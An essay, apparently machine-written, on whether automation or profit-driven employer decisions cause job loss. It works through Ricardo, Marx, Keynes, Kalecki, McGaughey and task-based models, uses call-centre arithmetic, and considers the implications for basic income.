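# Does Automation Destroy Jobs, or Do Profit-Driven Employment Decisions? The Evidence and What It Means for Basic Income

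## The question and the terms it needs

Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century over whether labour-saving machines can leave people permanently out of work. David Ricardo concluded in 1821 that they could. Jean-Baptiste Say replied that displaced workers would find other jobs once markets had adjusted, and for most of the time since, mainstream economists have been closer to Say's view. Artificial intelligence has reopened the argument, and some of the gloomiest warnings now come from the people building it. They tend to propose a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work.

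Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a careful version of this view in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He sees a "decent possibility" that AI will cause large and lasting job loss despite every effort to prevent it, and thinks this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology". If demand for labour falls permanently, he expects a large part of the workforce to need long-term income support, perhaps a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Elon Musk is less careful, and *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes him promising a "universal high income" in a world where work is optional. Politicians have begun to listen. According to *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* (Mureithi, 2026), the German chancellor Friedrich Merz, long cautious about basic income, now says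 the question deserves serious consideration.

The other side objects to the first step of this reasoning. Brian Merchant wrote in Gizmodo in 2019 that no robot is coming for anyone's job: "Management is." The labour lawyer Ewan McGaughey (2021), in *Will Robots Automate Your Job Away?*, developed the same suspicion into a full theory of unemployment. More recently Rougeot, in *Will AI take everyone’s job?*, complained that the debate jumps from an estimate of how many jobs AI could automate straight to basic income, as though people could only watch. These writers attribute the job losses to human decisions, so they think the way to intervene is to change those decisions or the laws that permit them. A cash payment afterwards may still be a good idea, but it doesn't change the decisions.

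Much of this quarrel is hard to follow because "losing jobs" can mean at least three different events.

### Jobs, redundancies and unemployment

A task is one piece of work, such as answering a customer's question about a bill. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution to amend the 19th ICLS resolution concerning statistics of work* (2023), which sets the standard for national statistics, defines a job as all the tasks that one person does, or is supposed to do, for one "economic unit", meaning a company, a public body or a household.

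Displacement happens when a machine or program takes over a task that a person was paid to do. The job itself may well survive, since an agent who no longer types up notes after each call still has calls to take. Rougeot cites the economists Soumitra Shukla and Alex Imas for the view that jobs with many dimensions are likely to last even if AI becomes very good at some of them.

Redundancy is the end of a particular job because the employer no longer wants a person to do that work. British law defines it somewhat more widely. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a dismissal counts as redundancy if the business is closing or moving, or if its need for employees to do "work of a particular kind" has ceased or diminished. The need may have diminished "for whatever reason", so new software, a lost contract or a change of strategy would all qualify. The Act also treats redundancy as a reason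 for dismissal, separate from the employer's act of dismissing someone, though people confuse the two in public debate.

Whether a person is unemployed depends on every employer within reach, not only on the one that cut the job. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts people aged 15 to 74 as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, could start within two weeks, and either looked for work in the past four weeks or have a job that starts within three months. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people as a percentage of the labour force, which is the employed and the unemployed together. The count doesn't depend on how people came to be out of work. It includes a school-leaver looking for a first job, but not a clerk who is made redundant on Friday and starts elsewhere on Monday. People who give up looking also drop out of the unemployment figures, so a low rate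 can hide a good deal of lost work.

Redundancy and unemployment can therefore move separately, even on a large scale. Mureithi reports an estimate by Andrea Nahles, head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, that AI could eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years while creating a similar number of new ones. If that is right, the total number of jobs will hardly change, and whether unemployment rises will depend on whether the people who lost the old jobs can do the new ones and live near them. Technological unemployment, a phrase John Maynard Keynes popularised in 1930, is the prolonged unemployment that results when the economy saves labour faster than it finds new uses for it.

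Two economic terms bear on whether it fails. Aggregate demand is total spending on goods and services in an economy, and employers hire to meet it. Investment is spending on new productive assets such as factories, equipment and software. Buying existing shares is not investment in this sense, because it only changes who owns them. A company that accumulates cash is not investing either.

Basic income needs a strict definition too, since politicians attach the name to many schemes. *About basic income*, published by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), the main international association of basic income advocates, lists five features. The payment is made at regular intervals, in cash, to individuals rather than households, to everybody, and without a means test or work requirement. It would therefore go to both a clerk who was made redundant and a colleague who kept her job, whereas unemployment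 insurance depends on having lost a job.

### Three claims that travel together

People who say that automation does not destroy jobs usually have one of three claims in mind, and often slide between them.

The *dismissal claim* is that managers, not machines, decide whether labour-saving technology leads to layoffs. Merchant argues that when robots are said to be "coming", there is usually a chief executive who wants a smaller operating budget and has just heard a sales pitch for software that does the work of thirty people in accounts payable. Taken literally, the claim is nearly a truism, since dismissal is by definition an employer's act. The version worth testing is that managers could have done otherwise and stayed in business. Merchant partly concedes the difficulty by saying that managers, who answer to shareholders and boards, "may feel as if they have no choice". The claim would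 be weaker if firms that bought the machine and kept their staff regularly went under, or if firms with very different owners, unions and dismissal laws all cut the same share of posts. It would be stronger if similar firms with the same machine treated their staff differently and all survived.

The *investment claim* is that the number of jobs in the whole economy depends on law, total spending and owners' willingness to invest, and not on technology. McGaughey states it without qualification, writing that technology may create redundancies but unemployment is "a purely social phenomenon". A country would be evidence against the claim if spending was strong, investment was high and the law supported employment, yet unemployment climbed and stayed up as labour-saving technology spread. This could happen if the investment went into assets that need very few people to run them, such as data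 centres. A milder version holds that good policy can offset whatever technology does to jobs. It is much easier to defend, but it drops the claim that the number of jobs does not depend on technology, since policy would otherwise have nothing to offset.

The *design claim* is that the pursuit of profit shapes which machines engineers build and which ones firms buy, so technology is not an outside force to which the economy reacts. Garrison Lovely argues along these lines in Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026). He traces the idea of the computer to Charles Babbage, who in the nineteenth century wanted to watch workers closely and split their work into standard, measurable tasks as a step towards automating it. Babbage recommended machinery as a check on "the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents", and Lovely sees Amazon's monitoring of its warehouse staff as a continuation of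 the same project with better equipment. Babbage's motives are suggestive, but they cannot show that a computer industry with other motives would have built something else. The claim would be weaker if publicly owned or worker-owned organisations, free to choose, commissioned and bought the same machines as everyone else, or if firms adopted machines as soon as they worked, whatever the price of labour. There is some evidence that firms do not adopt machines this readily. Alliance Manchester Business School reports that only 10% of US companies that could benefit from robots have installed them, and notes that hand car washes persist because people are cheaper than the drive-through machine. This supports the claim about what firms buy but has little bearing on what engineers build.

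A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy page that shares its title with Amodei's essay, accepts the dismissal claim: companies "can choose to retrain and redeploy rather than reduce headcount". The page also warns that AI may become a general substitute for labour, reducing demand for human work by more than many workers could absorb, and it proposes basic income only for the worst of three levels of unemployment. It can consistently hold these positions while rejecting the investment claim, at least in its strict form.

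### A call centre with 100 agents

Suppose a call centre employs 100 agents who each handle 10 calls a day, then installs software that lets each agent handle 20. If customers still make 1,000 calls a day, the work takes 50 agent-days instead of 100. For simplicity, assume each agent costs £100 a day and ignore all other costs, including the software. The employer can respond in at least five ways.

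| Response | Agents employed | Calls a day | Wages a day | Labour cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 1,000 | £10,000 | £10 |
| Dismiss 50 | 50 | 1,000 | £5,000 | £5 |
| Do not replace leavers | 100, falling to 50 | 1,000 | £10,000, falling to £5,000 | £10, falling to £5 |
| Halve hours at full pay | 100 | 1,000 | £10,000 | £10 |
| Halve hours and pay | 100 | 1,000 | £5,000 | £5 |
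| Cut prices until calls double | 100 | 2,000 | £10,000 | £5 |

Dismissing 50 people hands the whole saving to the owners at once, and the 50 pay for it.

If the firm stops replacing agents who leave, half the jobs still disappear, but nobody is dismissed. This takes between six and seven years if 10% of the remaining staff leave each year, and about two years if 30% do. The loss falls on the applicants the firm would otherwise have hired. They will probably never know it, and no count of redundancies will include them.

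If the employer halves the agents' hours at full pay, the agents receive the saving as free time. If it also halves their pay, the owners receive the same saving as they would from dismissing 50 agents, but the loss is spread over all 100. The official figures would barely show this, because under the statisticians' resolution one hour of paid work in the week is enough to count as employed. All 100 agents would still be counted as employed, on half their old income.

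Cutting prices passes the saving to customers and, unlike the other four responses, depends on them as well as on the employer. If the centre passes on the full saving and halves its price, it needs twice as many calls to keep all its agents employed. If it gets only 1,500, it has work for 75 agents. The economist James Bessen, interviewed in Tech Brew's *What we get wrong about machines taking our jobs* (2021), thinks labour-saving technology more often preserves or creates work than destroys jobs outright. That may not hold for a call centre, since people ring their bank when a card fails and will not ring twice as often because the bank pays less per call.

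All five responses start from the same software, which cuts the labour in a call from a tenth of an agent's day to a twentieth. The employer decides who gains and who loses from that, with the partial exception of the price cut. Asking whether the machine or the manager ended the 50 jobs is not very useful, because the dismissals required both the software, which let the firm answer 1,000 calls with 50 fewer people, and the employer's decision to dismiss them. A person can reasonably care more about whichever is easier to change.

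Whether the 50 find other work depends on more than the software and their employer. If other firms nearby are hiring for jobs they can do, the redundancies may cause almost no unemployment, but otherwise all 50 may be out of work for years. The outcome depends partly on what happens to the £5,000 a day that used to be paid in wages. If the owners spend or invest it, it creates demand for other people's labour, though perhaps in another town and another trade. If they leave it in the bank while the 50 cut back on their shopping, aggregate demand falls and other employers lose customers. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) raises this concern, that an economy may be able to produce more while its households can afford less. The investment claim is about this stage, which is several steps removed from anything the call-centre manager controls.

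Competition also limits the manager's freedom. A rival that installs the same software and dismisses 50 people has a labour cost of £5 a call. The firm that keeps 100 people on full pay still has a labour cost of £10, so the rival can charge £7 and take its clients, which puts all 100 jobs at risk. Halving hours and pay would match the rival's costs, so competition threatens keeping staff on full pay more than it threatens keeping staff at all. A law that bound both firms would remove the rival's advantage, though it might not reach a rival abroad. Rougeot treats the whole matter as a coordination problem of this kind, in which each decision to use AI may make sense for the firm that makes it, but the decisions together put millions out of work. In Rougeot's view, changing that outcome is a job for governments.

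## The argument in political economy

In the call-centre example, the owners keep £5,000 a day that used to go on wages. Whether that money is eventually used to employ people is an old question. Ricardo had long assumed that it would be, but in 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to explain why he no longer thought so.

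He used to reason that if a machine let the stocking trade make four times as many stockings with the same labour, but people only wanted twice as many, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs. The capital that had paid them would still exist, and its owner would want a return on it. Since people's appetite for comforts had no obvious limit, the owner would hire workers to make something else. Workers as a class would keep their wages and buy cheaper stockings.

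Ricardo decided he had confused two kinds of income. Gross produce is everything an economy makes in a year, and wages come out of it. Net produce is what owners have left after replacing what they spent on production. He had assumed that gross produce rose whenever net produce did. He now saw that a machine could leave its owner as well off as before, or better off, while shrinking the fund workers live on.

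His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. The workers make food and other necessaries worth £15,000 a year, which covers their wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine instead.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Every year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
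| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Value of machine built | none | £7,500 | none |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left to pay next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

In Ricardo's example, the owner is exactly as rich after the year spent building the machine as before, but much of his wealth is now in the machine and can't be used to pay workers. Only £5,500 is left for wages, so he has to dismiss more than half of them. From then on, the output of necessaries is half what it was. Ricardo argues that the owner has no reason to mind whether his gross income is £3,000, £10,000 or £15,000, provided his net income does not fall. He concludes that workers who think machinery often harms them are not merely prejudiced.

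The size of the loss depends on the assumption, which economists have since dropped, that employers can pay wages only out of goods that already exist. The more general point does not require that assumption. Owners install machines because doing so is profitable for them, which does not guarantee that everyone else's income will also rise.

Ricardo thought the damage could be temporary. Cheaper goods would let owners save more out of the same profit, and the new savings would eventually employ as many people as before. He also admitted that he had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, whereas real inventions arrive gradually and mostly affect where new savings go. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital that could not earn its best return at home would go abroad and employ nobody at home. In a remark that bears on the design claim, he wrote that machinery and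 labour are "in constant competition". Employers often cannot profitably use a machine until wages rise, so he saw less temptation to use machinery in America, where food was cheap, than in England.

### Machines and the people who own them

Ricardo's successors mostly preferred his earlier view. In *Capital* (1867), Marx attacks several of them, including James Mill and John Stuart Mill, for teaching that when machinery displaces workers, it necessarily frees enough capital to employ the same workers again. Later writers call this view the compensation theory.

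Marx gives the example of a carpet factory with 100 workers at £30 a year each. The owner dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 saved on machinery, which leaves no capital free to employ them elsewhere. If the machinery costs only £1,000, the remaining £500 could employ at most about 16 of the 50, and fewer in practice because some of it would have to buy materials. Building the machinery creates some work, but its price also has to cover materials and the machine-maker's profit, so it pays for fewer workers than the machinery displaces, and the machinery doesn't need replacing until it wears out.

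He then adds a fall in aggregate demand, which Ricardo's example lacks and which the call-centre redundancies could also cause. The 50 carpet-makers used to spend £1,500 a year on food and clothes. If nobody else buys those goods, redundancies spread to trades that have installed no machinery.

Marx calls it "an undoubted fact" that machinery as such is not responsible for cutting workers off from their livelihoods. He argues that machinery in itself shortens labour and increases wealth, but in its owners' hands it lengthens the working day and makes workers paupers. He says it took workers "both time and experience" to learn to attack the way owners used machines rather than the machines themselves. Brian Merchant drew the same distinction, between robots and management.

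But the economists Marx was attacking also held that machinery itself is not to blame. They reasoned that since the harm comes only from how people use machines, it is not a serious objection, and anyone who dwells on it must be against progress. Marx compares them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, blaming the knife for a cut throat and asking the jury whether they would abolish knives. So the premise of the dismissal claim does not favour either side by itself, and people have used it both to accuse employers and to excuse them.

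Marx also concedes that employment can grow in spite of machinery, and his arithmetic shows what this takes. A business lays out £500 a week, three-fifths of it on wages at £1 a head, and so employs 300 people. After it mechanises, only one-fifth goes on wages, and £500 employs 100. If the business then grows until it lays out £1,500 a week, it employs 300 again, and at £2,000 it employs 400. As a formula,

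jobs = (total capital × share spent on wages) ÷ wage.

In its strict form, the investment claim is only about total capital. In Marx's example, the share spent on wages matters just as much, and new machinery has cut that share by two-thirds. Investment has to triple just to return wage spending to its earlier level.

In *Capital*, Marx expected the share of capital spent on wages to keep falling. In his illustration, the ratio of spending on machinery and materials to spending on wages rises from 1:1 to 7:1, which reduces wages from half of capital to an eighth. Growth would draw some workers into jobs while new techniques put others out of work, leaving a permanent pool of unemployed and half-employed people that Marx calls the industrial reserve army. Employers benefit because they can hire quickly when trade revives, and because people with jobs accept harder terms when others are waiting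 to replace them. Marx quotes Herman Merivale, a former Oxford professor of political economy, who reasoned that if the country sent its surplus workers abroad during a slump, manufacturers would be short-handed as soon as trade began to recover.

Marx predicted that the surplus of workers would grow as capital did, but unemployment in the rich countries has risen and fallen since the 1860s without the upward trend he described. Later writers kept his account of how unemployment helps employers, which does not depend on that prediction.

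Marx also has better evidence for the design claim than Babbage's opinions. He says one could write a history of the inventions made since 1830 solely to arm owners against strikes. He cites James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who told a parliamentary inquiry about the self-acting tools he introduced after the engineers' strikes of 1851. The tools let him cut the number of grown men he employed from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose considerably. Here an inventor connects specific machines to a specific dispute. But tools that halved the number of skilled men would have appealed to Nasmyth even without a strike, so the dispute may have affected when he introduced them more than how they were designed.

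### Unemployment without new machines

John Maynard Keynes gave two accounts of unemployment six years apart, and each side quotes the one that supports its case. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he described technological unemployment as "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" on the way to abundance. He predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would rise between four and eight times within a century, and suggested sharing out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week. Even in this essay, he blamed unemployment partly on the banking system, which he said was stopping interest rates from falling as fast as they should.

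By 1936 Keynes had a theory in which mass unemployment could occur without any new technology. Skidelsky's *Labour's Paradise Lost* (2012) distinguishes this unemployment, caused by slumps, from unemployment caused by technology. Earlier economists had allowed for people between jobs and people who would not work at the going wage, and Keynes added "involuntary" unemployment.

Keynes argues in *The general theory of employment, interest and money* that employers decide how many people to hire based on how much they expect the public to spend on consumption and new investment. Suppose an economy with everyone at work produces £100 billion a year, and households spend 80% of their income. They will buy £80 billion of the output, and firms will be left with unsold goods unless somebody invests the other £20 billion. If investors are only willing to spend £18 billion, firms cut back until output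 is £90 billion, because the 20% that households do not spend is then exactly £18 billion. The economy can stay there, since no employer gains by hiring more people to make goods that nobody is buying.

This is the soundest part of the investment claim, but it does not establish the strict version because the theory holds technology constant. Keynes opens his chapter on the subject by assuming "a given state of technique, resources and costs". If output per worker doubles while total spending stays at £90 billion and prices do not change, firms need half as many people. Keynes showed that spending can fall short for reasons unrelated to machinery, but this does not rule out machinery also reducing employment.

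If governments can make up the missing spending, it is odd that business people object, since they would sell more. In *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), the Polish economist Michał Kalecki tried to explain why big business had opposed job-creating public spending in the United States, in France, and in Germany before Hitler, although it would have raised profits.

Kalecki argued that business leaders oppose government spending to maintain full employment partly because it reduces their political influence. When employment depends on private investment, and investment depends on confidence, a government has to avoid anything that might frighten investors. Once it learns to create jobs through its own purchases, it no longer has to. Business leaders also object to public investment, which might spread into industries they own, and to subsidies for ordinary people's consumption,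 which violate the principle that people should earn their living. Above all, if full employment lasted, employers could no longer use the threat of dismissal to control workers. Workers would strike more and defer less, and Kalecki thought business leaders valued discipline in the factory more than the extra profit from full employment. He predicted that governments would spend to end slumps and then cut back under pressure before full employment could last, as he believed the United States had done in 1937.

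Britain and several other countries kept unemployment very low for most of the next quarter-century, which fits this prediction poorly. Kalecki had allowed, however, that capitalism might develop new institutions to accommodate stronger workers. His argument concerns why a country might tolerate unemployment that it knows how to remove, whatever the original cause, and does not involve machines.

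### Unemployment as a legal choice

McGaughey builds on Keynes and Kalecki and goes further than either. He sorts explanations of unemployment into three views. The first is that every economy has a "natural" rate of unemployment, which strong unions and minimum wages push up. The second is that technology drives unemployment. The third is that unemployment results when the law lets owners of capital restrict what they supply to the job market. He accepts the third and says it is the only one with any credible evidence.

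He argues that the technological view's forecasts rest on guesswork and that governments have absorbed bigger shocks than any he thinks automation could produce. He also criticizes Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995) and the work of Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee (2013), which blame machines for American joblessness or stagnant pay, for overlooking the collapse of union membership and how easily American employers can dismiss people.

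The positive argument begins with inequality. Poorer people spend nearly all their income and richer people save more, so if too much income goes to the top, businesses will run short of customers. McGaughey quotes Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the Depression and compared the crash of 1929 to a poker game in which a few players had won most of the chips and the rest could play only on credit, until the credit ran out. Private investment also swings with the mood of investors. In its 1944 white paper on employment policy, the British government therefore committed to bringing public spending forward or delaying it to offset those swings.

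McGaughey stresses how little this cost. He cites the economist Robin Matthews, who pointed out that post-war British governments ran a surplus on their current spending. McGaughey infers that the promise to maintain employment was enough, because it gave businesses the confidence to invest. He may be right, but the surplus is also consistent with private investment being high because so much needed rebuilding after the war, in which case the promise was never seriously tested.

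McGaughey then turns to who controls investment. Most company shares ultimately belong to people saving for retirement, but asset managers cast the votes. In the United States, BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard combined would be the largest shareholder in 438 of the S&P 500 companies, and McGaughey estimates that fewer than 50 people in those three firms decide how to vote. Directors who answer to them can hoard cash and hold back investment in jobs. He argues that directors would have less incentive to do so if workers and savers held the votes, and that a tax on hoarded profits would also reduce that incentive.

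One step in this argument is weak. McGaughey draws from Kalecki the idea that employers have an incentive to restrict investment in jobs to weaken workers' bargaining power. Employers as a group might benefit from that, but a single company would bear the whole cost of giving up a profitable project, while its effect on national unemployment would be too small to notice and its rivals would share any benefit. Kalecki avoids this problem because his business leaders act through politics, where they can lobby together, and through a general loss of confidence, which nobody has to organise.

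McGaughey's evidence also does not fully support his conclusion. Most of it is evidence that good laws can keep people in work through a large shock. It does not follow that the shock has no effect where the laws are bad. He accepts that technology causes redundancies, so he must show that redundancies never add up to unemployment unless the law allows it. Even if he showed that, technology would still be part of the explanation in every country whose law does allow it.

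### Whether full employment causes inflation

McGaughey's plan also requires governments to be able to push unemployment very low without setting off inflation. Milton Friedman argued in 1967 that they could not do so for long. When unemployment is low, employers compete for workers and raise wages, and prices follow. Workers then expect prices to go on rising and ask for more, so keeping unemployment at the same low level takes higher inflation each year. In its simplest form,

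inflation this year = inflation last year + *a* × (natural rate − actual unemployment rate),

where *a* measures how strongly prices respond. If the natural rate is 5%, *a* is 0.5 and a government holds unemployment at 3%, inflation rises by one percentage point every year for as long as it keeps this up.

McGaughey calls the theory of a natural rate of unemployment "evidence-free". From 1945 to 1971, British unemployment stayed between 1.2% and 2.7%, and inflation averaged about 3% between 1952 and 1967. He blames the inflation of the 1970s on oil producers raising their prices. Friedman said nobody could know what the natural rate was, which makes the theory hard to refute. By 2019, the chairman of the Federal Reserve had conceded that the rate was lower than officials had thought. McGaughey also plots unemployment against inflation for Britain and the United States and finds no pattern.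 In a shorter version for the LSE's business blog, he concludes that the two "have no relationship".

The chart cannot support that conclusion, because Friedman's theory links unemployment to the *change* in inflation. In the example above, unemployment stays at 3% while inflation rises from 2% to 3% to 4% to 5%. Plotting one against the other would show no correlation, even though the example assumes the theory is true. A central bank that raises interest rates whenever it sees inflation coming would obscure the relationship further. One reader of the LSE post suggested comparing unemployment with inflation one, two and three years later, which would at least allow for delay. Another objected that inflation was already a problem in 1960s Britain, when employers were short of labour.

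Kalecki, whom McGaughey counts as an ally, accepted the link between low unemployment and inflation. He wrote that prices would rise if governments kept adding to demand after reaching full employment, and that stronger unions were more likely to raise prices than to reduce profits. Most economists today accept that very low unemployment can push inflation up, though they disagree about how low is too low. McGaughey's British figures are still useful in that narrower argument, because they make it hard to believe that an economy always needs 5% or 6% of its workers unemployed.

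He also makes a good point about hysteresis, the tendency of unemployment to persist because people who have been out of work for a long time find it harder to get a job. The economist Shaun Hargreaves Heap warned in 1980 that a government aiming at an unknowable natural rate of unemployment could overshoot and leave unemployment permanently higher. A wave of redundancies could also raise unemployment permanently if the government is slow to respond, whether a bank failure or new software caused it.

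Technology can also limit how far extra spending can reduce unemployment without causing inflation. If displaced clerks cannot do the jobs that employers are trying to fill, extra spending will bid up the pay of electricians and nurses while the clerks stay unemployed. Inflation then begins at a higher rate of unemployment.

### The $504 billion

McGaughey cites corporate cash holdings as evidence of restricted investment. He reports that non-financial companies in the United States held $1.68 trillion in cash by 2016, of which Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Cisco and Oracle held $504 billion. He says that this $504 billion could have given every unemployed American in 2017 a full-time job at $10 an hour for four years.

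Forty hours a week for 52 weeks is 2,080 hours, so each job costs $20,800 a year, or $83,200 over the four years. The money would pay for about 6.1 million jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 7 million unemployed people on average in 2017, so about 900,000 of them would still be without a job. At 35 hours a week, the bureau's threshold for full-time work, the money would pay for 6.9 million jobs, which is close enough to the number of unemployed people. The calculation is roughly right for wages, but it leaves out payroll taxes, supervisors, premises, and the equipment and materials the new employees would need.

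It is much weaker evidence of idle resources. A large company holds most of its "cash" as bank deposits, government debt and other companies' bonds, which means that it has lent the money to somebody. When Apple buys a newly issued Treasury bond, the government gets the money and spends it. If Apple later wants to hire people instead, it has to sell the bond to another investor, who pays with money that had also been held elsewhere. The idle resources in 2017 were unemployed people and any spare buildings and equipment, which would have been just as available if Apple had held no cash.

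Kalecki's account of public borrowing supports the same point. A government that wants to employ people can pay its suppliers by issuing new debt. A shortage of workers, plant or imported materials can still stop it, and company cash cannot make up for that shortage. The companies can also spend their $504 billion only once, whereas wages are due every month.

McGaughey's argument would be stronger if it were based on flows of income and spending. If companies as a group take in more than they spend, year after year, and nobody else borrows and spends the difference, total demand falls short, as Keynes described. This can happen, but American unemployment fell from 10% in late 2009 to just over 4% at the end of 2017, while the big technology companies were building up exactly these holdings. Perhaps it would have fallen faster if they had invested more, but the size of their holdings does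 not show that.

### Slow growth, competition and new work

In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), Aaron Benanav reaches a conclusion close to McGaughey's with an argument that has less to do with law. He starts from the fact that the number of jobs grows at roughly the rate of output growth minus the rate of growth in output per worker (productivity). If output grows by 3% a year and productivity by 2%, employment grows by 1%. If both rates then fall to 1.5%, job growth stops, even though machines are saving labour more slowly than before. Benanav thinks this is broadly what has happened since the 1970s. In his account, too many countries built factories for the same world markets, so returns fell and investment weakened, and people blamed robots for the resulting shortage of good jobs.

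If Benanav is right, weak investment explains more than fast automation does, which supports the milder form of the investment claim. But it also weakens the case for McGaughey's remedy, because one country's company law cannot do much about worldwide overcapacity. Benanav was writing before generative AI, and his accounting doesn't predict whether the pattern will continue. If output per worker began to grow by 5% a year and output did not keep up, the same accounting would show technology as the source of job losses.

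The philosopher Katharina Nieswandt doubts that automation will bring a life of leisure on a basic income, because capitalist economies have generally used higher productivity to make more things. Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour week by around 2030, for example, but that looks unlikely. Nieswandt seems right about what firms want, but she overstates the history, since people in rich countries work far fewer hours a year than they did in 1870. McGaughey gives collective bargaining much of the credit for the two-day weekend, so some of the gain did become leisure when workers could insist on it. Nieswandt's argument also implies that jobs will continue, which pessimists tend to miss. If firms turn every gain into more output, they will need people to produce it for as long as people remain worth employing.

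David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, responded to fears of automation in a 2015 article. He argued that machines replace people in some tasks and make them more valuable in others, so the same search for profit that removes a job in one place creates one elsewhere. Marx had granted much of this. Cheap machine-spun yarn at first gave hand-loom weavers more work and better pay, and drew so many people into weaving that 800,000 depended on it when the power loom arrived. He was unimpressed by the wholly new industries, though he was looking at railways and telegraphy quite early in their development. Gas, telegraphs, photography, steamships and railways together employed 94,145 people in England and Wales in 1861, compared with 1.2 million servants.

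So Autor is right that the profit motive creates jobs, and anyone who blames it for redundancies should also credit it with the hiring. But the profit motive does not guarantee how many jobs will be created, when, or at what pay. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, takes a position between Autor's and McGaughey's. It sees no basis for saying that automation has raised overall unemployment, and blames slow wage growth on policies that moved economic power away from low- and middle-wage workers.

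Marx's account of competition is a harder problem for the dismissal claim. He writes that competition makes each capitalist feel the laws of the system as "external coercive laws". An owner who stops expanding and cutting costs will not remain an owner for long. On this account, anger at a particular manager makes little sense, because the manager is only, in Marx's phrase, one of the wheels of the mechanism. Merchant's criticism of management assumes that managers have more freedom than Marx would allow.

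How much freedom managers have depends on the company. The hand-loom trade had thousands of small competitors with no money to spare. A firm with $100 billion in the bank does not have to dismiss anyone next quarter to survive. McGaughey's cash figures are weak evidence about national unemployment but fairly good evidence for the dismissal claim, at least for the firms that hold the cash.

### What it means to call something the cause

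Lawyers usually test whether something caused an event by asking whether the event would have happened without it. By that test, the call centre's software and its manager's decision were both causes, but their contributions can't be split into percentages. Similarly, a field 100 metres long and 50 metres wide has an area of 5,000 square metres, and nobody can say how much of that area is due to the length. The same is true of Marx's formula for jobs, which multiplies capital by the share of it spent on wages.

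If two fields are equally wide, any difference in their area comes from their length. Similarly, countries compared in the same year can all buy much the same machines, so laws and spending are left to explain differences in their unemployment. McGaughey relies heavily on comparisons of this kind. Someone who follows a single trade through the arrival of a new machine, while the laws stay the same, will find that the machine explains nearly all of the change. Both results can be right, because each comparison holds a different factor constant.

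People also use "cause" to assign blame, and a machine cannot be blamed because only a person or an institution can answer for a decision. This gives McGaughey's phrase "a purely social phenomenon" much of its appeal. But something can help explain an outcome without being to blame for it. Someone studying why stabbings had doubled in London would want to know whether knives had become more common, even though nobody at Sikes's trial should blame the knife.

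McGaughey might answer that law deserves priority because people can change it, whereas nobody can uninvent a machine. But how much the law must do depends on the machine. In Marx's example, investment had to triple to restore the lost jobs. Tripling investment over thirty years is an ordinary task of economic policy, but a government with only three years might fail even with excellent laws.

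## What formal models show

Marx's formula for jobs multiplied total capital by the share of it spent on wages. Economists today use a close relative:

total wages = output × labour share,

where the labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers and not to owners of capital. Automation usually raises output and lowers the labour share, so its effect on total wages depends on which changes more. Formal models cannot settle what AI will do to jobs, but they force people to write down their assumptions, and some well-known conclusions turn out to depend on just one or two of them.

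### Tasks, wages and the labour share

Most of these models share a framework. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a list of tasks that a firm assigns to either people or capital. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, uses the example of a shirt company, whose tasks include design, knitting, accounting and sales.

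If a clothing company buys a knitting machine, its knitters lose that task, and wages make up a smaller share of each shirt's price. This is the displacement effect. Shirts also become cheaper to make, so the company can sell more of them, and its customers have more to spend on other things. Both increase demand for workers in the remaining tasks. This is the productivity effect. Over time, firms also invent new tasks that people do better than machines, and Acemoglu and Restrepo call the result the reinstatement effect. In their model, automation always lowers the labour share and new tasks always raise it. Automation lowers the demand for labour when the displacement effect is larger than the other two combined.

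A simple version of the model gives an exact break-even point for the first two effects. In the version that Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, use, the labour share is 1 − J, where J is the fraction of tasks that machines do. If J rises from 40% to 43%, the labour share falls from 60% to 57%, and total wages fall unless output rises by at least 5.3%. How much output rises depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. With everyone in work and the stock of capital fixed, their equations imply that automating slightly more raises total wages only if

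ln(cost of the task with a worker ÷ cost with a machine) > 1 ÷ (1 − J),

where ln is the natural logarithm. When machines do 40% of tasks, the next machine has to cost less than about a fifth as much as the worker it replaces. A machine that costs half as much as the worker still raises output, but total wages fall. By the time machines do 80% of tasks, the next one has to cost less than 1% as much.

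These demanding thresholds apply only while the stock of capital is fixed. Automation raises the return on capital, so owners build more of it, which makes the remaining workers more productive. If investment continues until the return falls back to its original level, wages in this version end up higher than before. In Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example, the labour share falls by those three percentage points and output eventually rises by 10%. Total wages would be 5% lower before output responded, but end up 4.5% higher. Whether automation raises pay therefore depends largely on investment, as the investment claim would suggest, although the technology determines how much investment is needed.

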